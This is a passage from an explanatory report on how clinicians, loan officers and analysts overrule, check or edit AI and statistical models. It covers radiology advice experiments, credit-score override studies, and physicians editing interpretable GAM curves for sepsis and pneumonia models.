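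| Format | Right diagnosis, correct explanation | Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step by step | 90.8% | 94.0% | No cases | 30.4% |

The radiologists who read step-by-step explanations followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time, but so did those who saw almost no explanation. The step-by-step group also had better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when it explained its steps and in 75% when it did not. The group's advantage remained in a regression that controlled for whether the advice was correct. It disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, although this also removed cases in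 which the format could have mattered most. The 30% figure for the step-by-step group is based on only four patients, because GPT-4's step-by-step answers were wrong in four of the 20 cases.

The evidence against the list is stronger. When the model's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw the list still accepted that choice in 63% to 80% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diseases seems complete, so radiologists choose from it without considering others.

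The 94% in the table may be the most useful figure for anyone who wants to correct a model's reasoning. These radiologists accepted a correct diagnosis just as readily when the explanation for it was wrong. Accepting it was best for the patient, and because the researchers asked only for a diagnosis, some radiologists may have noticed the bad explanation without reporting it. But a hospital that learns of errors only through rejected answers will miss bad reasoning that happens to produce a correct answer, and the model may use the same reasoning on the next patient.

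### Correct advice that goes unused

Telling clinicians to be more suspicious would prevent some of these mistakes but cause others. In the antidepressant experiment, a clinician who always followed the top recommendation would have scored 0.667 on the cases that included recommendations. The clinicians averaged 0.356, almost the same as when they worked without the model.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied this opposite failure in 227 radiologists. They read chest X-rays in four conditions: with the image alone, with an AI's probabilities for each disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, where accuracy meant agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists'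 average accuracy, but seeing the clinical history did. The AI had not used the history, so this is another case of experts having relevant information that a model lacks.

The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, which made them more accurate when the AI was very confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues trace this pattern to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own information, and they treated the two as independent even though both were based partly on the same X-ray.

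An invented example shows why the second mistake does damage. Suppose half of a certain group of patients have pneumonia. A radiologist sees a shadow that is three times as common in patients who have it, so the odds are 3 to 1, or 75%. The AI also reports 75%. If its estimate rested on separate evidence, she could multiply the two:

$$\frac{3}{1} \times \frac{3}{1} = \frac{9}{1}, \qquad \text{or } 90\%$$

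But if the AI was responding to the same shadow, its agreement adds no new information, and her estimate should stay at 75%. If she treats only patients above 80%, and the AI's agreement pushes her estimate past that threshold, she will treat someone she would otherwise have correctly left untreated.

Giving the AI too little weight is less dangerous than counting evidence twice. A radiologist who makes only the first mistake moves part of the way towards the right answer, and in the researchers' model she always does at least as well with the AI as without it. Counting evidence twice can make her do worse than she would have without the prediction.

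Unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues recommend dividing up the cases. Depending on the AI's prediction, either the AI or a radiologist would decide most cases alone, and few patients would go to a radiologist who can see the AI's answer. This may well be more accurate, but when the AI decides a case alone, no radiologist can object to its reasons, so the hospital would need someone to review a sample of those cases.

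Vinas and colleagues cite research, some of it in health care, in which people and AI did better together than either did alone, but they point out that it usually involved AI with low error rates. The radiologists who had step-by-step explanations did better than unaided clinicians, but GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups that Spitzer and colleagues tested.

### What makes an error easier to notice

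The experiments differ in how a clinician could have found the error. A radiologist who doubts a diagnosis can look at the scan again, but the physicians treating Lyndsay syndrome could find the error only by tallying recoveries across dozens of patients. Expertise helps far more with the first kind of error, since knowing anatomy doesn't make anyone better at keeping a tally. A hospital should probably not rely on individual physicians to discover that a model misjudges a whole group of patients, because a statistician with the hospital's records is better able to do so.

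When the advice appears also matters. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. Physicians did too, especially when a language model's explanation came first. Physicians could counter this by committing to a diagnosis before they see the model's, but Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which early suggestions improved accuracy and late ones hardly helped. These findings are compatible because early advice has more influence whether it is right or wrong. The better order therefore depends on how often the model errs and how serious its errors are.

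A third option is to warn physicians about particular answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light. The rating averaged the assessments of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

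That is a useful gain from a simple addition, although the trial cannot show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light produced it. The trial may also overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers inserted the errors deliberately and the three other models had no particular reason to share them. When several models naturally make the same mistake, the light could be green. RuleEdit, a tool for correcting a model through rules, also uses warning cues.

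All these trials contained far more errors than a hospital would tolerate. In most of them, a third to a half of the recommendations were wrong. A physician who sees one error in 50 cases may be less alert to it. But someone who uses the same tool every day can learn which errors it tends to make. Participants in the antidepressant experiment could not do this because the experiment attributed each recommendation to a different model.

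### What radiologists want to do about an error

Radiologists who use an AI tool daily report learning to anticipate its errors. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand. The radiologists had all used AI for chest X-rays for four years. Several described making a preliminary diagnosis from the film before consulting the AI, then returning to the film wherever the two disagreed. They had also learned which findings the AI often got wrong, and checked those more carefully.

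Some of the errors the radiologists described were obvious to them. The AI repeatedly mistook nipple shadows, heart monitor leads or features of bone for disease. One radiologist said that a tool that keeps misreading the same obvious things feels unreliable, and that being able to flag the mistakes would help. The radiologists considered this ability essential. They wanted to mark a finding as right or wrong, show where the error was and optionally add a short comment, without leaving the screen on which they read the X-ray.

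The AI experts found a bare "incorrect" too little to work with and hoped to learn the type of error, the part of the anatomy involved and the likely cause. But they also knew that giving more detail would mean more work for doctors. One pointed out that a single extra click becomes 100 extra clicks for a doctor who does the task 100 times. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong propose a compromise in which the radiologist clicks "agree", "uncertain" or "disagree", and can choose whether to mark the location or write a comment.

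Clinicians will not report every error through a feedback button. One radiologist said that some doctors accept the AI's answer even when it is wrong because they are afraid to argue with it, and worries about liability for disagreeing could add to that fear. An AI expert thought that physicians more often trust these tools too little than too much. These were experienced users who had largely accepted the technology, so people who were new to it or refused to use it might have described different problems.

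Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong deal mainly with how radiologists would send feedback, and much less with how they would learn what it changed. But a radiologist who has reported the same mistake about a monitor lead ten times needs to know whether anyone has read the reports and whether the next version of the model still makes it. The optional comment also matters because a bare "disagree", like a loan officer's override, doesn't give the reason.

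## What happens when lenders and analysts overrule a model?

Lenders are better placed than radiologists to learn from disagreements with a model. They can record each override of a credit score and see within a year or two whether the borrower is repaying, while radiologists who disagree with a model may never find out whether they were right. Researchers have also run experiments inside lending companies, with real money at stake. Overrides improved results in some of these studies and worsened them in others, depending largely on what the staff knew and what they stood to gain.

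### Scores, cutoffs and reason codes

A bank that uses a scoring model sets a cutoff, lends to applicants who score at or above it, and refuses the others. A higher cutoff reduces losses but turns away more people who would have repaid. *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's guidance for examiners who inspect credit card lending, notes that some banks also have a person review each application that scores within a set range.

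Bankers call an approval below the score cutoff a low-side override and a refusal above it a high-side override. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* distinguishes three types of override by the reason for them. An informational override rests on a fact the loan officer knows but the score leaves out, such as that hospitals rotate their trainees. A policy override follows a special rule for certain applications, and an intuitional override rests on judgment alone. The bank can record the reason as a code on the loan.

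Suppose 10,000 people apply to a bank in a year, and 7,000 of them score at or above the cutoff. Loan officers refuse 350 of these and approve 300 of the 3,000 who score below it. The FDIC's formulas give

$$\text{high-side rate} = \frac{350}{7{,}000} = 5\% \qquad \text{low-side rate} = \frac{300}{3{,}000} = 10\% \qquad \text{overall rate} = \frac{650}{10{,}000} = 6.5\%$$

These rates show how often the officers overrule the score, but not whether they are right to. To find that out, the bank has to follow the loans. Suppose that applicants right at the cutoff default 10% of the time, which is the most the bank will accept, and that the scores of the 300 approved below it implied a default rate of 20%. Two years later, the bank finds:

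| Reason code for approval below the cutoff | Loans | Defaults the scores implied | Actual defaults | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New information about the applicant | 100 | 20 | 8 | 8% |
| Special rule for existing customers | 80 | 16 | 12 | 15% |
| Officer's intuition | 120 | 24 | 25 | 21% |
| All | 300 | 60 | 45 | 15% |

The total suggests that the officers have some skill, since 45 borrowers defaulted and the scores implied 60 would. But the 15% default rate is still above the bank's limit. The codes show that officers with new information chose well, while those who relied on intuition did no better than the score. The bank could keep the informational overrides and stop the intuitional ones. The exact figures are uncertain, because with eight defaults among 100 loans the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. The bank also can't draw up the same table for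 the 350 applicants its officers refused, because it never lent to them.

The FDIC warns that a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cutoff score, though it accepts a temporary rise while staff get used to a new scoring system. It also treats a complete lack of exceptions as a possible warning, because the bank's policy may be too vague for anything to count as an exception. *Bulletin 1997-24* (1997), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another US bank regulator, listed excessive overrides among the misuses of credit scoring that the agency's examiners had found.

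Overrides can also hide discrimination. Unequal treatment is more likely among applicants who are neither clearly good nor clearly bad risks, and many of these applicants score close to the cutoff. According to a question-and-answer page on BankersOnline, a trade site, examiners informally looked for discrimination at lenders that overrode more than 10% of scores, although that figure was not in any written procedure.

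### A slider for trade credit

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested what happens when lenders can adjust a model's recommendation more easily. The lenders were 428 suppliers that let business customers pay for goods later. All subscribed to Credit2B, a company whose neural network predicts whether each customer will pay on time. Credit2B uses the prediction to recommend a credit line, the most the customer should owe.

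At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers got a slider on their screens, set to the recommended credit line. Credit2B told them to move it if they had private information about the customer. The other half kept the old screen. In that half, some suppliers needed a senior manager's approval to depart from the recommendation, and others had to follow it strictly. The experiment therefore compared more discretion with less, and had no group in which every supplier always followed the model.

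Suppliers with the slider departed further from the recommendations but did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and moved credit towards customers with lower scores. Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more among their customers than in the control group. A late payment could be only a few days overdue, which is much less serious than the defaults banks worry about.

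The improvement came almost entirely from private companies with no social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones with social media accounts. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model could already use the information these companies make public. A supplier could still know more than the model about a customer with little public information. One supplier had told the researchers in a survey that its rapport with certain clients made it more comfortable with them than the score suggested.

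Payment got worse among customers with many competing suppliers. The suppliers may have accepted this knowingly, since their orders grew 68% more than the control group's, although the order data came partly from customers' own projections. A supplier can take more risk to win sales without thinking that the model's payment prediction is wrong. *Machine plus man* (2020), the published version, reports in its abstract only that the slider's effects were more pronounced in competitive markets.

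The adjustments may also have contained a lot of noise. When several suppliers with the slider dealt with the same customer in the same month, their adjustments differed widely. Costello and colleagues attribute this to private information, because public information would have moved the adjustments in the same direction, but random guesses would differ just as much. The improvement in payments is better evidence of private information, because random adjustments would be unlikely to produce it. However, that evidence covers only two months of results, and the researchers had not registered in advance which groups of customers they would compare. Costello also served on Credit2B's advisory board.

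### Underwriters who bid for car loans

In a much larger experiment, replacing human underwriters with an automated system improved the results. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) studied one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States, which buys loans from dealers. The lender randomly assigned each of about two million applications to a human underwriter or the automated system, and made roughly 140,000 loans.

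The human underwriters' loans earned a 26.4% profit, and the machine's earned 2.7 percentage points more. The machine's loans were 1.6 points less likely to default and had interest rates 0.44 points higher. The profit gap was about the same when Jansen and colleagues looked only at completed loans.

The underwriters did especially badly just below one of the lender's limits. Loans for more than 125% of the car's value required an exception and a higher interest rate, so an underwriter who wanted to win a risky borrower's business could offer a lower rate by keeping the loan just under 125%. In that range, the underwriters' borrowers had lower credit scores, more debt relative to income and more past bankruptcies, yet they paid less interest than similar borrowers the machine approved. After three years, the default rate in that range was 8 percentage points lower for the machine's loans.

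The experiment shows how discretion near a cutoff can go wrong when staff have a reason to get loans approved. A bank that counted only formal exceptions would have missed the problem, because these loans complied with the limit. The experiment did not test whether the underwriters could have improved on the machine's recommendations.

### Facts outside the file

The two experiments appear to give conflicting results on hard cases. The suppliers' discretion helped most when little public information was available about a customer. In the car-loan experiment, according to the published abstract of *Rise of the Machines*, people and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse than the machine as loans became riskier and more complex.

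The most likely explanation is that the suppliers had their own sources of information. A supplier deals with its customers regularly, may visit their premises, and hears about their future orders. A car underwriter works mostly from an application sent by a dealer. If the facts in the file make default hard to predict, reading them more closely may not help, and the model is better at combining them. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* summarises research by Liu (2022), which found that loan officers at a small-business lender used fewer of the recorded facts than a machine-learning model did and gave more weight to the conspicuous ones.

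People may also know that conditions have changed. Khoei asks why many car lenders still rely on human underwriters when automation seems to do better. These lenders mostly automate decisions above a certain credit score and use people below it, so similar borrowers just above and just below the threshold go through different processes. Automated underwriting did better in stable times, but human underwriters did better after the COVID-19 pandemic began, perhaps because the models were trained on records that contained no comparable shock.

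### Useful knowledge, favouritism and fatigue at one lender

A small-business lender in China's Zhejiang province relied on loan officers until 2020, then let an AI decide alone until mid-2023. When regulators capped interest rates, the AI was less able to charge risky borrowers enough to cover their risk, and it refused so many applicants that it held back the company's growth. The company then hired new loan officers to make the final decisions. The AI analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer then meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who handled the application.

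Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, analysed about 18,500 of the loans the officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of them. On average the officers also lent more, charged less and gave borrowers longer to repay:

| | AI's recommendation | Officers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average credit amount | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Average interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
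| Average term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Average profit per loan | 13,377 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

For each loan, the researchers measured the officer's contribution as

$$\text{deviation in profit} = 100 \times \frac{\text{profit on the officer's terms} - \text{profit on the AI's terms}}{\text{amount the officer lent}}$$

The officers increased profit on 52% of the loans, but the average deviation was −0.5% because a few loans went very badly. Suppose an officer lends 100,000 yuan for a year at 14.5%, where the AI recommended 80,000 at 18%. If the borrower repays in full, the officer's loan earns 14,500 yuan and the AI's would have earned 14,400, a deviation of +0.1%. If the borrower repays only half the principal and no interest, the officer's loan loses 50,000 yuan and the AI's would have lost 40,000, a deviation of −10%. The officer would need about 100 fully repaid loans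 of this kind to make up for one such default.

The profit on the AI's terms is hypothetical. When the AI recommended refusing a loan, the researchers used the terms it had attached to that application and assumed that the borrower would have repaid the same share. The average profit therefore can't show whether the company should have refused those borrowers. The sample also leaves out applicants the officers turned down. The study is more useful for comparing officers' decisions under different conditions.

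Loan officers contributed more to profit when their written comments contained soft information, facts that are hard to put into a standard form. One officer noted that a food processor's son was willing to help pay the interest, and another noted that a construction firm had stable clients and collected its bills on time. Such information mattered most when the officer approved an applicant the AI would have refused.

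Favouritism and targets had the opposite effect. Officers contributed less when they had a personal connection to the borrower or to the employee who brought in the application. They also contributed less when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when they might still have been trying to meet a weekly target.

Difficult cases and tiredness reduced the officers' contribution too. Officers did worse when borrowers also had loans elsewhere or were in industries the officers did not know, and they did worse during peak hours and in the half hour before dinner. These measures of complexity and fatigue together explained more of the variation in the officers' contribution than soft information and conflicts of interest combined. A lender that blames bad overrides only on favouritism may therefore miss that its officers are handling too many applications or unfamiliar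 ones.

In July 2024, the company began explicitly counting the default rate of officers' past loans in their performance reviews. Soft information then added more value and most of the conflicts of interest did less harm, so rewarding officers for good loans seems to make their judgment more honest. However, complexity and fatigue did more harm, perhaps because officers now had more to think about in each case.

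### Disagreeing in the right cases

A loan officer has to choose carefully when to overrule a model that is usually right. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) describes a field experiment on loan evaluations with an algorithm that was already very accurate. Only some evaluators could see the main signals behind its recommendations. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that seeing the signals did not make evaluators disagree with the algorithm much more often, but it made their disagreements more accurate.

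The evaluators did best when they overruled the algorithm for giving signals that seemed to contradict one another or didn't fit the case. These overrides prevented wrongful refusals without adding many bad loans, but disagreeing with the algorithm too much made their decisions worse.

This result is more encouraging than the antidepressant experiment, in which a list of facts behind a wrong recommendation did not help clinicians. One reason may be that people who evaluate loans with the same algorithm can learn the patterns in its output, which the clinicians had no chance to do. Another may be that the evaluators had more information to check the explanation against. In Lu and Zhang's experiment at an Asian microloan company, reported in *1 + 1 > 2?*, evaluators did significantly better when they had both extensive information about the borrower and the machine's explanation. Their loans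 in that condition defaulted less often than when the machine decided alone, according to the summary of the study under the title *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*. Lu and Zhang think the combination made evaluators reconsider cases and notice connections that the machine had missed.

### Why a small adjustment makes people accept a model

A loan officer who remembers one bad recommendation from a model may overrule later good ones for reasons that have little to do with the borrower. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. They often choose the human even after watching the algorithm do better.

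This aversion is not universal. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) concluded that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. The two results may be compatible if people trust an algorithm at first and become averse to it after seeing it err. Loan officers see a model's errors regularly, so aversion is probably the more relevant risk for a bank.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) tested a way to reduce people's reluctance to use algorithms. In three studies, participants made forecasts for money and chose between their own judgment and an imperfect algorithm. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even when the researchers allowed only very small changes, and their accuracy improved as a result.

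The gain came from persuading people to use the algorithm at all, so it does not show that their changes were improvements. A tight limit also restricts the damage that bad changes can do. If the algorithm forecasts *f*, the true outcome is *y*, and a person may change the forecast by an amount *a* of no more than *d*, then

$$|f + a - y| \le |f - y| + d$$

Suppose people's own forecasts miss by 25 points on average, the algorithm's miss by 17, and people can adjust the algorithm's forecasts by at most 5 points. Even if they move every forecast the full 5 points in the wrong direction, the adjusted forecasts miss by 22 on average, which is still better than people's own forecasts.

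But the same limit can block a necessary correction. A five-point adjustment would have raised the junior doctor's score only from 43 to 48, and the lender would still have declined her for a reason the loan officer knew to be bad. Allowing small adjustments is a good way to get officers to use a sound model, but for informational overrides, a bank needs a separate route that allows larger changes and requires evidence.

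A person's involvement can also make customers more willing to accept a model's advice. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (*My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, 2025) worked with a large European savings bank that gave some customers investment advice from an AI alone and others advice on which a human banker had the final say. The bankers did not make the advice worse. Customers were more likely to follow it when a banker had been involved, especially when the decision was riskier, and they earned more as a result. The bankers helped mainly by persuading customers to follow the advice, which would be harmful if the advice were bad.

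### What the model learns from an override

Credit2B did not save the slider positions, so its model could not learn from them directly. Costello and colleagues had to infer them from how much each supplier lent. Credit2B did receive the suppliers' monthly payment records, which could show that a customer had handled a larger debt, but not why the supplier had agreed to lend more.

Approvals below the cutoff still give a lender valuable data on repayment by some applicants the model would have refused. But training on these loans carelessly can introduce a new error, similar in cause to the asthma error in the pneumonia data. In the worked example, the 100 borrowers approved on new information defaulted 8% of the time instead of 20%. If the bank adds their loans to the training data without the information that persuaded the officers, the model may learn that low scorers in general are safer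 than it had predicted, and so raise the scores of applicants who have no such information in their favor.

The FDIC's guidance also warns that overrides can seriously compromise a model's results and later attempts to validate it. Reason codes help because they let the bank analyse overridden loans separately. But a code such as "new information" is too vague for a model to learn from. Similarly, a model can learn more when a fraud analyst blocks a payment and marks the delivery address as suspicious than when the analyst only blocks the payment.

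Analysts' judgment can also go into the model before it makes a prediction. Chen, Cheng and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues in which an AI analyst was also given human analysts' forecasts. The human forecasts were most useful for companies with thinly traded shares, many intangible assets, volatile earnings or a high risk of financial distress. The AI weights each forecast, which avoids some of the inconsistency of case-by-case overrides, but it still doesn't learn what the analysts knew when they made their forecasts.

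To learn that, the lender has to turn the officers' reasons into features. If the Chinese lender's officers often approve borrowers whose relatives offer to help, the lender could ask every applicant about family support and record the answer. After enough loans, the AI could estimate how well family support predicts repayment and apply that estimate even to applicants whose officer was tired or would not have thought to ask. However, once the answer affects the score, an officer with a target to meet has a reason to exaggerate it. Jansen and colleagues cite earlier research in which loan officers manipulated recorded facts to get applications approved. The lender would therefore do better to require the relative's signature than to accept an officer's word that the relative is willing to pay.

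## How can an expert edit a model whose workings are visible?

A lender has to collect new data and retrain the model to turn a loan officer's reasons into new features. Experts can correct a model much faster if it consists of curves they can see and redraw. Physicians have used software for redrawing such curves to edit two medical models, one for sepsis in children and one trained on the pneumonia records that produced the asthma error.

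### One curve for each feature

Both are generalized additive models (GAMs). A GAM gives each fact about a patient a score and adds up the scores:

$$g(y) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} f_j(x_j)$$

The features are x₁ to x_k, and β₀ is a starting score that every patient gets. Each f is a shape function, the curve that gives one feature's contribution at each of its values. The link function g puts the prediction y on a scale where scores can add up. When y is the probability p of an outcome such as death, that scale is usually the log-odds:

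$$g(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{so a total score } s \text{ gives} \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

A total of 0 means a risk of 50%, and a total of −2.2 means about 10%.

Credit analysts already know this form, because GAMs match the additive scorecards common in credit risk, as *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) points out. The hypothetical lender's model that declined the junior doctor was a scorecard of this kind, but it added the same 2 points for every $10,000 of income. A GAM can give the first $10,000 more points than the tenth. This flexibility matters in medicine because risk rarely rises in a straight line. Weld's *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) explains that in the pneumonia model, age hardly affects the risk of death in young patients, but the risk climbs rapidly after 67.

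Training usually divides a continuous feature such as age into bins and gives each bin one constant score, according to *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025). The resulting curve is a series of flat steps, so an expert edits it by changing a few numbers in a table. The expert can change the scores for age without affecting those for asthma or any other feature.

The curves also describe exactly how a GAM computes a prediction, as *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) notes, whereas LIME only estimates how a neural network reached its answer. But the curves don't show what causes the outcome. In an intensive care example from *Neural Additive Models* (2020), the predicted risk of death rises with bilirubin, a breakdown product of red blood cells, then drops at the highest levels. A physician can see that drop at once but still has to work out whether it is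 real.

### Deleting the asthma score

Suppose a hospital admits pneumonia patients whose predicted risk of death is at least 10%, and its model gives asthma a score of −0.5. If a physician sets that score to zero, the total for every patient with asthma rises by 0.5. Three invented patients with asthma show the effect:

| Log-odds before | Risk before | Log-odds after | Risk after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
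| −4.0 | 1.8% | −3.5 | 2.9% | Home, as before |
| −2.5 | 7.6% | −2.0 | 11.9% | Hospital instead of home |
| −1.5 | 18.2% | −1.0 | 26.9% | Hospital, as before |

An expert can remove an effect completely and still change few decisions. The edit multiplies each patient's odds of death by about 1.65, but it changes the decision only for those whose original risk was between 6.3% and 10%. In the real pneumonia model, the asthma score was only −0.2. Deleting it would have raised the second patient's risk from 7.6% to 9.1%, and the hospital would still have sent her home.

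Zero may not be the right score either, because a physician who considers asthma dangerous in pneumonia would expect a positive score. But the hospital records can't show how high it should be.

Many GAMs also contain terms for pairs of features, written f_ij(x_i, x_j). For example, Weld describes a term for age and cancer that gives younger cancer patients a higher risk, perhaps because people who develop cancer young tend to be critically ill. The two models the physicians edited each had ten pair terms. These terms complicate editing, because if one of the pairs includes asthma, deleting the asthma curve leaves part of asthma's effect in place. They are also harder to read, because they are plotted as heat maps instead of lines.

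### The tools of GAM Changer

Changing a GAM used to require someone who could write code. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, introduced GAM Changer, a program that runs in a web browser and lets people edit the curves with a mouse. The user chooses a feature, draws a box around part of its curve and clicks a tool. The table shows what the main tools do to three neighbouring bins with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3:

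| Tool | What it does to the selected bins | New scores |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolate | Draws a straight line from the first bin to the last | 0.2, 0.25, 0.3 |
| Align | Gives them all the score of the leftmost bin (or the rightmost, or the average) | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Delete | Sets them all to zero | 0, 0, 0 |
| Make monotone | Removes every fall (or every rise) with as little change as possible | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |

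Zero stands for average risk, because the program first shifts each curve until its average over the training data is zero. If 10% of patients had asthma and a score of −0.2, everyone else would therefore have a score of about +0.02. Deleting only the asthma score would still leave patients with asthma slightly below the rest, so the physician would have to delete both scores to remove the difference entirely.

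The monotone tool uses isotonic regression, a method for finding the rising sequence closest to a given one. If the old scores are s₁, s₂ and s₃ and the bins contain w₁, w₂ and w₃ patients, it looks for new scores z that solve

$$\min_{z} \; \sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i (z_i - s_i)^2 \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad z_1 \le z_2 \le z_3$$

The step from 0.2 to 0.5 is a rise, so it can stay. The step from 0.5 to 0.3 is a fall, so the method merges those two bins and gives both their average score. If the two bins have equal numbers of patients, that average is 0.4. If the second bin has 300 patients and the third has 100, it is 0.45, because the method gives more weight to bins with more patients. If the third score had been −0.3, with equal numbers of patients, the last two bins would have averaged 0.1, which is below the first bin's 0.2, so the method would have merged all three.

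When the second and third bins are the same size, averaging them lowers the second as much as it raises the third. A physician who wants to fill the dip without lowering anyone's predicted risk should therefore align the third bin with the second, which gives 0.2, 0.5, 0.5.

GAM Changer recalculates the model's accuracy after each edit, either for everyone, for the patients in the selected bins, or for a group such as women. It also lists the features on which the selected patients differ most from the rest. To measure the difference, it compares how the two groups are distributed over a feature's bins. If half of all patients but 70% of the selected ones are women, the distance is

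$$\sqrt{(0.7-0.5)^2 + (0.3-0.5)^2} \approx 0.28$$

and sex would appear above any feature with a smaller distance. The program stores every edit with the time and a comment, lets the user undo it, and requires the user to confirm all edits before saving the model.

### Edits to the sepsis model

A physician on the research team had trained a GAM to predict which children needed treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The records covered 26,564 children at a large hospital, with seven measurements each, such as temperature and blood pressure, and 83 keywords from the description of why the child had come. The model uses breathing rate and blood pressure as differences from the normal value for the child's age. Its AUC was 0.865. The physician edited the model during a video call with three other researchers.

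| Feature | Pattern in the curve | Edit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Risk peaks at about 96°F | Interpolate from 95 to 96.5°F | Nothing in physiology makes 96°F more dangerous than 95°F |
| Temperature | Risk dips between 103 and 104°F | Align with the plateau that starts at 100°F | Doctors may have delayed treatment to see whether drugs brought the fever down |
| Temperature | Several small dips between 104 and 105.5°F | Make monotone | The dips do not fit physiological knowledge |
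| Breathing rate | Risk falls at more than 21 breaths a minute below normal | Align | No physiological explanation |
| Breathing rate | Risk fluctuates from 7 to 40 above normal | Make monotone | Once breathing is too fast, faster breathing should only add to the risk |
| Systolic blood pressure | Risk falls as pressure drops beyond 15 below normal | Align at the peak score of 0.38 | Such readings suggest sepsis or a faulty measurement, and a false alarm is safer than a missed case |
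| Systolic blood pressure | Risk fluctuates around 60 to 80 above normal | Interpolate | No physiological explanation |

The edit at 103°F corrects an error much like the one about asthma. The label recorded whether a child was treated for sepsis. If doctors waited to see how the fever responded, some sick children would count as untreated, and the risk would look lower than it was. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers offered it only as a possibility.

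Clinical knowledge also affected the choice of tool. Interpolating the curve for fast breathing would have made it smoother but erased a plateau between 8 and 28 breaths above normal. Children with asthma or bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways, often breathe at these rates and seldom need treatment for sepsis. The monotone tool kept most of the plateau. The physician also left in place an odd, sudden rise in risk at blood pressures more than 95 above normal, because although those readings are probably errors, a false alarm seemed the lesser harm.

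The physician considered it "deeply safer" to remove unpredictable behaviour, and feared that a child might die because a reading fell into one of the dips. That is a strong reason to raise the dips. However, isotonic regression also lowers the peaks next to them, so some children's scores must have gone down. The first edit in the table also lowers the scores of children at about 96°F. A preference for false alarms does not justify these reductions, which are justified only if the physician was right that the peaks were noise.

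### Edits to the pneumonia model

The team also edited a GAM trained on the 14,199 pneumonia patients. *GAM Changer*, an earlier paper on the program (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), reports that this GAM had an AUC of 0.853, about the same as two less readable kinds of model (0.850 and 0.845). This time a researcher made the changes, after discussing them with a physician.

The predicted risk dropped suddenly at age 100, to the level of patients 30 years younger. The other two kinds of model had learned the same drop, but it was harder to find in them. The team gave patients over 100 the same score as patients just under 100. In a sample of 5,000 patients, the edit affected 28 people, a disproportionate number of them women. It turned two correct predictions of survival into wrong predictions of death, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004.

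Whether the edit was right depends on what caused the drop. Wang and colleagues suggest that a few unusual patients may have produced it, or that people who live so long have genes that help them recover. Weld suggests that doctors may treat patients more aggressively once they reach 100. If centenarians really are hardier, the original curve was right. If they survived because of extra care, the original model repeated the asthma error, and following it would deny them that care. The records of 28 people can't show which explanation is correct, and neither can the two new mistakes, which show only how those patients fared with the treatment they got. Without good evidence that people over 100 are safer, the physicians weighed the consequences and preferred to risk admitting some of them needlessly.

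The second edit dealt with a sudden 4.89% rise in the predicted risk of death at age 87. The team drew a straight line from 81 to 87, which raised the predicted risk for people between those ages. Weld wonders whether doctors treated patients less aggressively from about age 86. If so, the oldest patients' high scores partly reflect poor care. Raising the scores of slightly younger patients does not correct that, although it would still get more of those younger patients into hospital.

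Finally, the team deleted the asthma score. Wang and colleagues call this a step in the right direction but acknowledge that further experiments are needed to determine whether the score should be higher.

### Seven data scientists and a loan model

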